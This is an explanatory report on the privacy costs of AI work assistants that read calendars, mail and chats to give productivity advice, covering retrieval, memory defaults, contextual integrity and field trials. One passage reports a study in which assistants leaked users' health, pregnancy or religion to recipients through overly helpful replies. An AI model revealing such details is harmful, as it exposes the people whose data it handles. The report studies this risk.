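# Privacy trade-offs of AI assistants that read work calendars, messages and documents to give productivity advice

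## What does a work assistant read, and how does that become advice?

A work assistant is an AI system that connects to a person's work accounts and answers questions from what it finds there, usually in calendars, emails, chats, meeting transcripts and files. Microsoft sells one, Copilot, with Microsoft 365, its office software package, which includes Outlook for mail and Teams for chat and meetings. Google builds its own, Gemini, into Gmail, Calendar and Drive. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can do the same work once a user links them to a mailbox.

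Many requests to a work assistant need little data. Drafting a reply takes one email thread, and summarising a report takes one file. Advice about how somebody works needs more, because almost anything in their accounts might be relevant.

Karin, an invented worker who handles claims at an insurance company, asks her assistant why she never finishes her work. Her calendar shows an appointment every Thursday afternoon, her mailbox has a thread with human resources about leave, and her chats include a complaint to a colleague about her manager. Any of these might help explain the unfinished work, but Karin would probably not show any of them to a stranger.

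### From the question to the answer

The assistant needs access to Karin's accounts before she can ask it anything. Copilot already has it because it runs inside her employer's own space on Microsoft's service. Microsoft limits it to material that Karin's login can open, so it cannot look in Dana's mailbox. An assistant from another company needs a separate link. For Claude to read a Microsoft work account, Anthropic requires an administrator at the employer to approve the link once for the whole company. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the owner of the company's Claude workspace must also switch on the connector. Karin then signs in with Microsoft, which gives the connector a temporary credential to act with her rights, so she never hands over her password. The credential renews itself, and by default the link lapses only after 90 days without use.

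Each link comes with a list of permissions that determine how much of an item the assistant can read. Mail.Read lets it read whole emails, while Mail.ReadBasic gives it only metadata, such as the sender and time. Chats have a similar pair, Chat.Read and Chat.ReadBasic. Anthropic lists the narrower permissions as alternatives with limited functionality, and Claude's email search needs Mail.Read. Anthropic lists no narrower permission for calendars. Employers can withdraw individual permissions in Microsoft's administration console, so the same assistant may read very different things at different companies.

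When Karin types her question, the assistant first searches for material that might help answer it, a step the industry calls grounding. Copilot does this through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365. Google describes its own system to customers in more detail. That system plans which folders and people to check, searches mail, calendar, files and meeting notes at once, searches further if it finds too little at first, and tidies the results. It matches by meaning as well as by word, so a search for "financial projections" also finds a document titled "Q3 Revenue Estimates". The search can therefore reach Dana or HR even if Karin doesn't mention them.

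*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well office assistants keep confidences, describes the search formally. The user has a data store $\mathcal{D}$. At step $t$ the assistant runs a retrieval tool $\tau$ with a query $q_t$ and gets back a set of entries $o_t = \tau(\mathcal{D}, q_t)$. After $T$ steps it holds everything the searches returned, $\mathcal{E} = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} o_t$. For a task that ends in a message to somebody, the paper divides $\mathcal{E}$ into entries the message needs and entries the recipient should not learn. It leaves out irrelevant entries because a search usually returns related things. That is a simplification, but it points to a real difficulty. An HR thread that the recipient should not see turns up for the same reason as the useful material, because it is related to the question.

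The language model that writes the answer doesn't search Karin's mailbox itself; the assistant copies the passages it has found into the model's prompt, next to her question, and sends the whole text to wherever the model runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, call this "personalization via prompting". To imitate commercial products in an experiment, they collected personal details from participants, rewrote them as calendar entries and notes, and put them into the prompt as structured text.

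The reply comes back the same way. In Claude, it includes citations to the emails, events and documents it draws on, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Karin can use them to check the advice and see which of her emails went into it, though they may not include everything the search found.

Assistants keep some of this data after they reply. Copilot keeps the question and the reply in Karin's chat history, and Anthropic also keeps the data that its Google connectors retrieved, for as long as the chat exists. A passage from the HR thread would then be stored in two places. Most assistants now also have a memory, a set of notes about the user that they reuse in later conversations. Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the user's own mailbox. They include facts that Copilot saved, details that it inferred from past chats, and standing instructions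 from the user. ChatGPT can form memories from linked accounts too, although OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists exceptions, including some sensitive sources.

### Work Insights

Copilot's memory used to draw mainly on people's job profiles and what they typed into Copilot. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (28 October 2026), a post for administrators, reported that Microsoft had added a feature named Work Insights for all users of the premium version. By default, Copilot now also learns about users from their Teams chats, meeting transcripts and Outlook emails.

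Microsoft's documentation supports this. It defines work insights as details learned from work content, gives the same three examples, and ties the insights to a work or school account and the employer's plan. Copilot also studies a user's sent emails so that its drafts match the user's tone. Users can ask "What do you know about me" to get a summary, and can tell Copilot to forget a detail. On its page for administrators, Microsoft calls the source material "private communication data" and treats the administrator's enabling of the control as consent to use it. Microsoft also says that it uses each user's data only for that user and that other users cannot see it. But the control is on by default, so the consent may come from a setting that nobody at the user's company ever touched.

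Microsoft had already told customers about a very similar feature, called "communication memory", in an August 2025 notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025). Language models would summarise the main points of a user's emails, chats and meetings, and keep each summary for as long as the original existed. Microsoft warned that the summaries could be wrong and promised links to the sources. Users could remove a summary only by deleting the email or message behind it. Microsoft's *Enhanced M365 Copilot Memory* (2026), a January entry in its product roadmap, then described a memory built on activity across Microsoft 365.

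This memory and the live search have separate switches. The button for live search is labelled Work IQ, Microsoft's name for the layer that connects a person's mail, files, chats and meetings. With Work IQ off, Copilot stops referring to work data, but Microsoft says that it still draws on the user's profile and personalisation preferences. The Topedia post describes a test with personalisation turned off instead. When the user asked Copilot what it knew about him from his work content, it still answered from his work data and ignored only the saved memory.

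With live search alone, the assistant finds Karin's HR thread when she asks a question to which it seems relevant. With memory, it may already have a note that she is arranging leave when she asks for help with a presentation.

Google's counterpart, Workspace Intelligence, supplies Gemini with context from Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive so that users need not provide it each time, according to Google's announcement *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (22 April 2026). All four sources are on by default, and Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains how an administrator can switch off each one. Gemini then stops actively searching that source but can still use a file that the user names or has open. Individual workers have less precise control. They can turn off the "smart features" in their own settings, but this also turns off every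 Gemini feature in Workspace.

Topedia Blog found that administrators can exempt a group of users from Copilot's personalisation but cannot turn off only part of it. An employer therefore cannot let Copilot remember a worker's preferred writing style while stopping it from learning from her chats. The comparison with Google is a little unfair, since Google's switches control searching and Microsoft's controls what Copilot learns.

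### Telemetry, metadata, content, and what Karin says herself

What reaches an assistant falls into four kinds, which expose the worker to very different degrees.

Telemetry consists of counts and timings. Microsoft's Viva Insights, an older product that gives people feedback on their working habits, runs largely on it. Microsoft's *Privacy guide for Personal Insights* gives examples such as how much time a person spends in meetings and email each day, who she works with most, and who she is losing touch with. Only she can see these figures. Some go slightly beyond what she could have counted herself, such as the share of recipients who opened an email. Viva Insights gives that figure only for emails to five or more people, and never as 0 or 100 percent, because either number would reveal whether each recipient had opened the email.

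Microsoft's *Personal insights FAQ* lists the data Viva Insights uses. For an email, this includes the time, sender, recipients and whether somebody has read it. For a calendar entry, it includes the subject, duration, attendees and status. Microsoft counts subject lines as metadata, which normally means facts about an item, although a subject line is written text and can reveal the whole message. The FAQ also lists statements from the body of emails, which Viva Insights turns into reminders of promises, so even a product that deals mostly in counts reads some content.

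Content is the text of emails, chats, transcripts and documents. The remaining kind is whatever the worker types into the assistant. Karin's three items look like this at each level of access.

| | Telemetry | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday appointment | Two hours a week with no work activity | "Dr Amsel", Thursdays 2 to 4 pm, no other attendees, every week since March | A note in the entry: the clinic's address and "bring list of medication" |
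| HR thread | Six more in the month's email total | "Reduced hours, documents needed", six messages between Karin and an HR officer | She asks for a four-day week during treatment, and asks HR not to tell Dana the reason |
| Chat complaint | Fourteen chat messages after 9 pm on a Wednesday | Karin to Tom, an hour after a call with Dana | "She gives me new files on Wednesday night and on Friday she wants to know where the old ones are" |

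With telemetry only, the assistant can tell Karin that she spends 22 hours a week in meetings and rarely has an unbroken hour. It would suggest fewer meetings. It might also suggest Thursday afternoon for focused work, because a tool that counts only meetings would treat those hours as free.

Metadata corrects that mistake. The assistant now finds a fixed commitment on Thursdays and a burst of late messages after the calls with Dana, and can advise Karin to stop planning deadlines for Fridays. But the prompt now also includes the doctor's name and the subject line about reduced hours.

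When the assistant can read content, it can connect the items. New files arrive on Wednesday night, just before the shortest day of Karin's week, and Dana asks about the old ones on Friday. The advice can now be specific: ask Dana to hand over new files on Mondays, and agree on a smaller caseload along with the reduced hours. To give this advice, the system has read about Karin's treatment, her request for confidentiality and her opinion of her manager. Karin's case is invented, so it cannot establish whether real workers get better advice this way, but it shows how the items that explain a problem at work can be the ones a worker guards most closely.

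Karin might also tell the assistant that the treatment leaves her exhausted on Fridays, a fact not recorded in any of her accounts. She chooses each thing she types, but she agrees only once to link her mailbox, and after that the search determines what the assistant reads.

### The other parties, and whose account it is

Karin's colleagues also have a stake in this, because their words are in her accounts. An assistant that reads her complaint in the chat also reads Tom's replies. Google states in a note for schools and universities that Workspace Intelligence can reach files and chat messages that other people have shared with a user, whether or not those people have access to the feature.

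The employer buys the assistant and sets it up. The assistant vendor, such as Microsoft, runs the product that does the searching. The model provider runs the language model that receives the prompt. Vendor and provider are the same company when Karin uses Gemini or Claude directly, but they may be different companies in Copilot. Microsoft uses Anthropic's models in parts of Copilot, including its Researcher tool and Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and files. Anthropic acts there as a subprocessor, a contractor that may use the data only to provide the service. Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor in July 2026. The setting for OpenAI was off at first, on 9 July, and turned on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had refused, as Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) had warned. Passages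 from Karin's mail can therefore go to a company that neither she nor her employer actively chose.

What a work assistant can read depends partly on who holds the account. An employer account is bought and configured by the employer, who can also inspect it. A personal account is held by the worker, even if she uses it for work. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new connections to other services generally stay off on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan until an administrator allows them, while on the Business plan they are on by default. With a personal account, Karin chooses which services to connect.

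By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from its business plans, but on personal plans it may train on eligible conversations, depending on a setting. It exempts data that comes directly from a linked Gmail, Calendar or Drive, but not text that the user pastes in or that ChatGPT repeats in its reply. If Karin's personal ChatGPT quotes the HR officer's email back to her while the setting is on, that quotation may become training material. However, her employer has no administrator access to her personal account, whereas authorised administrators of eligible Enterprise workspaces may be able to retrieve conversation records.

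Workers can also connect personal AI accounts to work data. A worker with a personal Claude subscription can try to link it to her work mailbox, and the link will work if her company's administrator has approved it. OpenAI lets companies on its Enterprise plan block such links on request. In its example, an employee named Alice opens her personal ChatGPT, tries to connect an app through her work address, is refused and has to switch to the company's workspace. The block does not remove existing links. Microsoft lets employers permit staff to use Copilot from a personal subscription on work documents, and it then protects the data according to the account used to open the file. None of these controls stops a worker from copying an email and pasting it into a chatbot on her phone.

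### Contextual integrity

Karin's doctor, an HR officer and Tom each know one of her three items, so none of the items is strictly a secret, and asking whether they are private or public doesn't help. Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, information comes with the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it, and a flow of information that breaks those norms is a breach of privacy.

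Fu and colleagues, whose test is based on the theory, describe an information flow by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared). In the HR thread, Karin is both subject and sender, and the HR officer is the recipient. The type of information is health and working hours. The transmission principle is that HR uses the information to settle Karin's leave and does not tell Dana why she needs the leave.

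Suppose Karin now asks the assistant to write to Dana and explain why a report is late. If the draft mentions the treatment, the flow breaks the term that Karin had set, because the recipient has changed, even though the subject, sender and type of information are the same.

Her original question is harder to judge. Only Karin gets the answer, but the thread's text has passed through an assistant vendor, and perhaps a separate model provider, for a purpose unrelated to processing leave. Some would say she authorised this by asking, but she asked about unfinished work and had no say in which emails the search would pick. Fu and colleagues treat the user's task as the transmission principle. That is practical for a test, but it would settle Karin's case too quickly, because her task was vague and the search determined what it covered.

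When Karin links her chats, she can waive only her own expectations, not Tom's. He sent her messages about Dana on the principle that friends at work can grumble to each other. The permission check that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all rely on does not help him. It correctly establishes that Karin may open the messages, since he sent them to her, but it does not test what they are for or on what terms he wrote them.

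## How much better is the advice when the assistant can read more?

Some researchers have built small agents that coach people on their working habits, then asked those people what they thought. Others have measured the effects of giving Copilot to hundreds or thousands of employees. Copilot reads mail and files, but most people use it to write and summarise.

The most complete study of coaching is *From User Surveys to Telemetry-Driven AI Agents* (Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at Microsoft Research. CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing, accepted it for 2025. The team surveyed 363 employees of a large American technology company, then built an agent and tried it on 40 others.

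### What employees asked for

In the survey, 280 people (77.1%) said that a productivity agent would help them, and the researchers asked only them the remaining questions. Of these, 74.6% wanted moderate to high personalisation, but only 54.3% were comfortable sharing personal information with the agent, and 20.7% were uncomfortable. More, 73.2%, were comfortable sharing high-level telemetry about their work if it improved the guidance.

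The researchers didn't ask the other 83 people about sharing, so the percentages slightly overstate support for it. Of all 363 people, 56% said they were comfortable sharing telemetry. The doubters' reported reasons had more to do with usefulness than privacy. One managed their time well but struggled to care about dull or badly defined tasks, which an agent was unlikely to fix. Others expected factual errors or worried about losing skills.

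The 280 people most often wanted help with meeting summaries (68.2%), writing documentation (62.9%), briefings at the start of the day (56.8%), summaries of their work (56.1%) and finding information (53.6%). Almost all of these tasks require the assistant to read content. For example, it can't summarize a meeting if it only knows how many meetings took place. So the data that most people were happy to share would not support the help that most of them wanted.

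They also preferred proactive suggestions (60.4%) to help only when they asked for it (27.5%). An agent that offers suggestions unprompted also has to look at the data unprompted. But only 4.6% chose "supervisor" as a role for the agent, and in their written comments people warned against nagging and micromanagement.

### A coach with a month of telemetry

For the trial, the researchers recruited 40 employees who had not answered the survey and gave each a $25 gift card. A tool collected figures for the previous month from each person's Viva Insights pages. These covered how many meetings the person organised and attended, how many ended on time or overlapped with others, how many emails the person sent and read in each hour of the day, how many colleagues they worked with, how much uninterrupted time they had, and on how many days work spilled into the evening. The tool did not collect message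 text. Participants could check and change the figures before submitting them.

Each person then saw their own figures in three formats, in random order: a dashboard of charts that resembled Viva Insights, a written narrative with suggestions, and the agent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote the narrative and suggestions from the figures. The agent was a GPT-4 chatbot with the figures in its prompt and instructions to be professional, friendly and not pushy. It could give advice but not carry out tasks.

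One user asked the agent how to improve their communication habits. The agent pointed out heavy email traffic between noon and 3 pm, which it treated as the user's most productive hours, and after-hours messages on 11 of 28 days. It suggested moving email to less productive times. This advice is more specific than a general tip about email, and the agent needed only counts to produce it. But the agent contradicted itself in the same reply, recommending both fixed slots for email and spreading it evenly through the day.

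Most of the 40 participants liked the agent. Twenty-nine (72.5%) agreed that its use of telemetry improved its ability to give personalised and empathetic support, and 30 agreed that it fitted its suggestions to their situation. Only two found it too intrusive, while 33 (82.5%) disagreed. But when asked to rank the three formats, 55% put the dashboard first, 27.5% the agent and 17.5% the narrative. The dashboard was also rated good or better by 81%, against 66.7% for the agent. Several people wanted both, with the dashboard's charts for an overview and the agent for follow-up questions.

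On average, people spent more than five minutes with the agent and about one minute with each of the other formats. The extra time may not reflect interest, because the agent's replies averaged 208 words and took about 33 seconds to arrive. The researchers accept that the delays may explain part of the difference.

None of this measures what telemetry adds. The dashboard, the narrative and the agent all used the same figures, so the ranking shows only how people like to see their data. The 72.5% figure comes closer, but nobody in the trial used the agent without telemetry, so participants were guessing at the difference. The finding on intrusiveness is also narrow, because participants had volunteered to share some counts and had just looked them over. Their answers don't show that they would approve of an assistant that searches their mail.

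The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. All the participants worked for one technology company, and 21 of the 40 were product managers. The session lasted about half an hour, and nobody checked whether anyone acted on the advice or got more done. Because the sample was small, the researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large up to 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. The ranking result meets both thresholds (p < 0.01), but the difference in "excellent" ratings meets only the looser one (p = 0.07).

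GPT-4 is also an old model. It was so unreliable at arithmetic that the researchers avoided asking it for complex calculations, and newer models might find much more in the same month of figures. But a better model cannot recover facts that telemetry does not contain. Nepal and colleagues say their data may have missed influences on productivity such as changes in workload, reorganisations and personal circumstances. For Karin, workload and personal circumstances are most of the explanation.

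An earlier study came closer to showing a change in behaviour. Nepal and colleagues describe this 2020 study by Ted Grover's team, in which 40 people used an agent that helped them schedule focused work, monitored them for distractions and asked about their mood. The participants scheduled more time for focused work and said they felt more productive. The agent's ability to put focus sessions into their schedules may have mattered more than the information it had about them.

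### Cameras, a microphone and a heart monitor

*AdaptAI* (Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at Plaksha University in India, that collects much more than telemetry. It takes a picture every five seconds from a camera showing the wearer's view, and also captures the screen. It transcribes speech from a microphone and reads heart activity from a chest strap or smartwatch. It then calculates pNN50, the percentage of successive intervals between heartbeats that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. It treats a value under 20 as high stress, 20 to 50 as moderate and over 50 as low.

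Every 15 minutes the system condenses all this into a table of what the wearer has been doing. A language model uses the table to suggest activities, such as a five-minute walk after hours of coding, unless the wearer is in a meeting or doing something else the system rates as critical. A chatbot also uses the table and takes a more encouraging tone when the wearer seems stressed.

Fifteen people aged 19 to 42 tried AdaptAI on a maths test, a typing test, a web page to code and some data entry, about 40 minutes of work in all. In the control phase, they used a chatbot that ran on the same large version of Meta's Llama model but had no sensing or suggestions. They rated the workload on six scales for each of the four tasks, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. With AdaptAI, 10 of the 24 ratings improved significantly, eight of them in typing and data entry. The maths test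 improved only on time pressure, and the coding task only on frustration.

On a separate five-point scale, participants' average stress rating fell from 3.16 to 2.72, and their satisfaction with their own performance rose from 3.28 to 3.85. They also reported better focus. The gain in time management was not significant.

These results are encouraging for a first prototype, but they are weak evidence. The abstract mentions better task throughput, but the results come only from questionnaires and include no figures for speed or errors. Participants did the same tasks in both phases. The researchers describe the control phase first and don't mention varying the order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Their test on the five-point ratings also treated one person's answers about several tasks as if they came from different people, which makes a small sample look larger.

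Even if the gains are real, the sensors may not have caused them, because the AdaptAI phase added sensing, unprompted suggestions and a change of tone all at once. Someone stiff from typing may feel better after any reminder to relax their shoulders, and a timer could provide one. The privacy risk to other people is clearer. Gadhvi and colleagues warn that the camera and microphone may record people nearby who haven't been told, and suggest processing the data on the device to reduce the risk.

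### Copilot in the field

The trials of Copilot are far larger, and the strongest is a randomised experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, received Copilot. The researchers, three of them at Microsoft, tracked both groups' work through telemetry without seeing any content.

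Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours. They answered about as many email threads as before and gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than anywhere else.

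Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a news summary of a 2026 update to the paper, gives slightly different figures. In the second half of the trial, workers who used the tool at all spent about two fewer hours on email each week, and the average reduction among everyone offered access was 1.4 hours. The estimate for users is lower than the earlier one partly because it covers a broader group, 80% of the people with access.

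Dillon and colleagues think email changed and meetings did not because a worker can reorganise her inbox alone but needs other people's agreement to shorten meetings. Only about 12% of the median participant's close colleagues had Copilot. Advice has the same limit. The best suggestion in Karin's case, that Dana hand over new files on Mondays, helps only if Dana agrees. Reading more mail might help an assistant find the right suggestion, but it doesn't make Dana more likely to agree.

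The largest of several British government trials, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), involved 20,000 civil servants for three months and had no comparison group. The 7,115 who answered the survey estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of them did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

The tax authority, HMRC, estimated a smaller time saving. It allocated 3,000 licences at random and adjusted its estimate for uneven use and for enthusiasts being more likely to answer surveys. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, the saving was 2 to 3% of the working week, or about an hour, which is less than half of what 26 minutes a day would add up to. In the same trial, 46% of non-users mentioned security and data privacy as concerns.

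The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and compared how long each group said it spent on eight routine tasks. After adjusting for factors including job, grade, age and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and without the adjustment for interest in AI, the estimate was only 11 minutes.

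The 19-minute figure is also odd. It is the average of the savings on the eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. Together, those savings would come to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. It is believable that Copilot saves time, but not that it saves this much.

### Which gains depend on reading more?

Two of the evaluations break the time savings down by task, so it is possible to ask how much access each gain required. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff returned diaries recording each use of Copilot in one week and their estimate of how long the task would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent as a loss if staff threw the result away or did the task only because they had Copilot.

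| Task | What Copilot needs to read, roughly | Department for Business and Trade: minutes saved per task | Department for Work and Pensions: minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | The request, perhaps a file | 78 | 20 |
| Summarising research | The documents concerned | 48 | 24 |
| Summarising a meeting | One transcript | 42 | 9 |
| Writing an email | One thread | 12 | 25 |
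| Searching for information | Potentially every file and message | 42 | 26 |
| Scheduling | Calendars | −36 | 19 |

The two columns use different units, so they cannot be compared line by line. Within each column, several of the larger savings come from tasks that need only a few items, which the user could select herself. Karin could have had most of the benefit of drafting and summarising without giving the assistant ongoing permission to search her mailbox.

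Search is the exception, and it is the best argument in these trials for broad access, because an assistant can't find a forgotten document in places it isn't allowed to look. Search produced the largest time saving at Work and Pensions, and over 70% of users in the Government Digital Service trial agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent looking for information. However, one user at Work and Pensions complained that Copilot returned irrelevant documents that shared only a single word with the request.

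Scheduling is the closest of these tasks to advice about working time, but the trials had conflicting results. The Department for Business and Trade found a loss of 36 minutes per task, though from only 14 diary entries. The Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes a day, and the Government Digital Service found one of 9 minutes a day.

The Department for Business and Trade also watched people work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes on average compared with more than 41. They wrote emails only 13 seconds faster, and their Excel analysis was slower and worse. The groups were tiny, but the results are a useful check on the diaries, in which users had reported large time savings on data analysis. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made anyone more productive, though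 it had not set out to collect much evidence on this.

None of the Copilot trials measured advice. Business and Trade sorted its diary entries into 16 categories, and none of them, except possibly "other", covers questions about workload, priorities or habits. The eight tasks at Work and Pensions don't include advice either. Dillon and colleagues could see how long people spent on email but not what they asked Copilot, so they cannot tell whether it summarised a thread or suggested which message to answer first. Copilot can review an inbox and flag what needs a reply, so some of the time saved may well come from such suggestions, but nobody has measured how much.

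### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies varied how much the assistant could read while keeping everything else the same. Nepal and colleagues gave every format the same telemetry. AdaptAI introduced its sensors and suggestions together. The Copilot trials compared people with and without the whole product, so their results combine the effects of the model, its place inside Outlook and Word, and its access to work data. Some of the workers without Copilot in the trial by Dillon and colleagues may have been using ChatGPT, an interesting contrast, but the researchers tracked only Copilot.

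A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could put the same question to the same model with four different prompts: telemetry only, telemetry and metadata, both of those plus content, and only what the worker chose to type. Workers would rate the answers without knowing which was which, and a few weeks later the researchers would check whether they had followed the advice and whether it had helped. The typed-only version matters most, because a few sentences from Karin about her Thursdays and Dana's habits might improve the advice as much as a search of her whole mailbox. Finding volunteers willing to expose their content would be harder, and those who agreed would probably be less worried about privacy than most.

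The Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation does not compare the paid Copilot with the free one, which can hold a conversation and write text but has no access to the department's data. That comparison would have been a simpler version of this test. It would have shown roughly what the access is worth, although the paid version also has more features. The department gave the free version to all staff only in April 2025, the month after its surveys closed.

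## What can work data reveal that the worker never said?

An assistant that reads a worker's mailbox can infer things that nobody wrote there. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which holds facts a user stated, from inference, which goes beyond them. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She doesn't mention her role, her relationship with the manager or her illness, but a language model can plausibly guess all three from general information about workplaces. A work assistant could also base its guesses on months of calendar entries and messages that Alice wrote for other reasons.

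### From a trace to a guess

A trace of someone's behaviour supports a guess if it is more common among people with a certain characteristic than among everyone else. Suppose 5% of a company's staff are looking for another job, so the odds that any one of them is looking are 1 to 19. Suppose also that job seekers are three times as likely as their colleagues to block out an hour at midday with no attendees. For somebody with such a block, the odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. The general rule is

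$$\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(\text{not } A \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid A)}{P(c \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

where $A$ is the characteristic and $c$ is the cue. Two more independent cues of the same strength would raise the odds to 27 to 19, or 59%. Weak cues from a calendar, a mailbox and a chat history can therefore add up to a fairly strong guess. But cues often share a cause. Three emails about one dental appointment are worth little more than one, and a system that counts them separately will be too confident.

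A language model has learned from its training text roughly which traces go with which circumstances, so it can draw such inferences without being given the percentages or doing this calculation explicitly. The examples below are invented, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Guess | Telemetry | Metadata | Content | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Short absences that become more frequent | "Appointment" every four weeks, then every two | Asks to move a trip from May to January | Physiotherapy, and a wedding in May |
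| Job search | More gaps at midday | Calls with an outside recruiter | Asks a former colleague for a reference | She is hiring for her own team |
| Union activity | More messages to people outside the team | Twelve people from six departments, no managers, every Tuesday | "Ballot", "recognition" | A committee for the summer party, which is voting on a venue |
| Burnout | Work late at night, slower replies | Cancelled one-to-one meetings | "I can't keep doing this" | School holidays, and a joke about the coffee machine |
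| Conflict with a manager | Fewer messages between the two | HR copied into their threads | A formal tone where there used to be jokes | HR is running a reorganisation |

Metadata narrows down what telemetry leaves open, as with Karin's Thursday appointment. Contacts alone may reveal union activity, since an unusual group that starts meeting without its managers stands out even if nobody reads its messages. A reader can learn more from the content, but can also be misled by missing a joke.

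### What models can guess from text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, location, income and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about a 240th of the time. GPT-4 correctly placed one commenter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", because drivers there often make them. Software that strips personal details from text didn't stop the models from inferring attributes, because they could still use local phrases and context.

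The 85% figure measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which they assigned by carefully reading the profiles and could have got wrong. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. An employer already knows most of the eight attributes about its own staff. Staab and colleagues tested income but not health, religion or money trouble, which matter more at work.

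*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replies written by recent models reveal such attributes. An assistant received 27 ordinary facts about an invented person, plus three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. It then replied to a routine request about a hotel, flight, meal or meeting. A second model, playing a curious recipient, saw only the reply and had up to three guesses about the sender. The study counted only cases in which the assistant could complete the task without using the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate at which the recipient guessed the attribute when the assistant had never seen those records.

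| Model, told not to overshare | Named the attribute | Recipient inferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The assistants often gave the attribute away by being helpful. They asked for low-sodium food for a person with high blood pressure, requested an aisle seat and fully cooked meals for a pregnant woman, or mentioned that a Jewish user had to be back before sundown on Friday. The rates somewhat overstate how often a single email would leak the attribute, because the researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed it.

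Removing words such as "type 1 diabetes" from the records barely helped when the surrounding facts, such as a tax deduction for insulin and glucose monitors, remained. In a further test by Huang and colleagues with GPT-6.1 Sol, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reliably help either.

According to *Beyond PII* (2025), a model may be able to guess someone's job, age or location from workplace jargon, weekend plans or a favourite restaurant. Users find it hard to notice such risks and redact the clues because they never wrote the sensitive fact down.

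### Predicting burnout and performance

Researchers have also tried to use workers' digital traces to predict how they feel, mostly with statistical models rather than language models. They usually give people a questionnaire, then test whether the traces predict the answers.

Estévez-Mujica and Quintane (2018), in *E-mail communication patterns and job burnout*, analysed 52,190 emails among 57 employees of a research and development company without reading their content. Their models explained up to 34% of the variation in burnout scores. When the researchers split employees into higher and lower risk, the models flagged everyone in the higher-risk group, and 73% of those flagged belonged there.

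That is a strong result for metadata, but it comes from one small company. The number of emails people sent or received did not predict burnout. People who had frequent two-way contact with superiors tended to have more burnout, while those who sent more emails at night and at weekends tended to have less. An assistant that treated late emails as a warning sign would have flagged the wrong people in this company.

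Studies of doctors are larger, because the software that doctors use for patient records logs almost everything they do. Tawfik, Shanafelt and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders*, studied 477 primary care physicians and chose 214 measures, such as appointments, messages and time spent on notes. Their burnout model had an AUROC of 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of ranking a random burnt-out physician above a random one who wasn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model in an earlier study of 88 trainee physicians, summarised in *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning*, scored 0.595.

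The same logs were much better at predicting who would answer the wellbeing survey at all, with a score of 0.88, partly because the physicians who never answered had far fewer appointments. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who ignores a survey to keep their feelings private. Tawfik and colleagues estimated that 52% of the physicians who didn't respond were burnt out, compared with 28% of those who did, although the burnout model is too weak to give a reliable figure.

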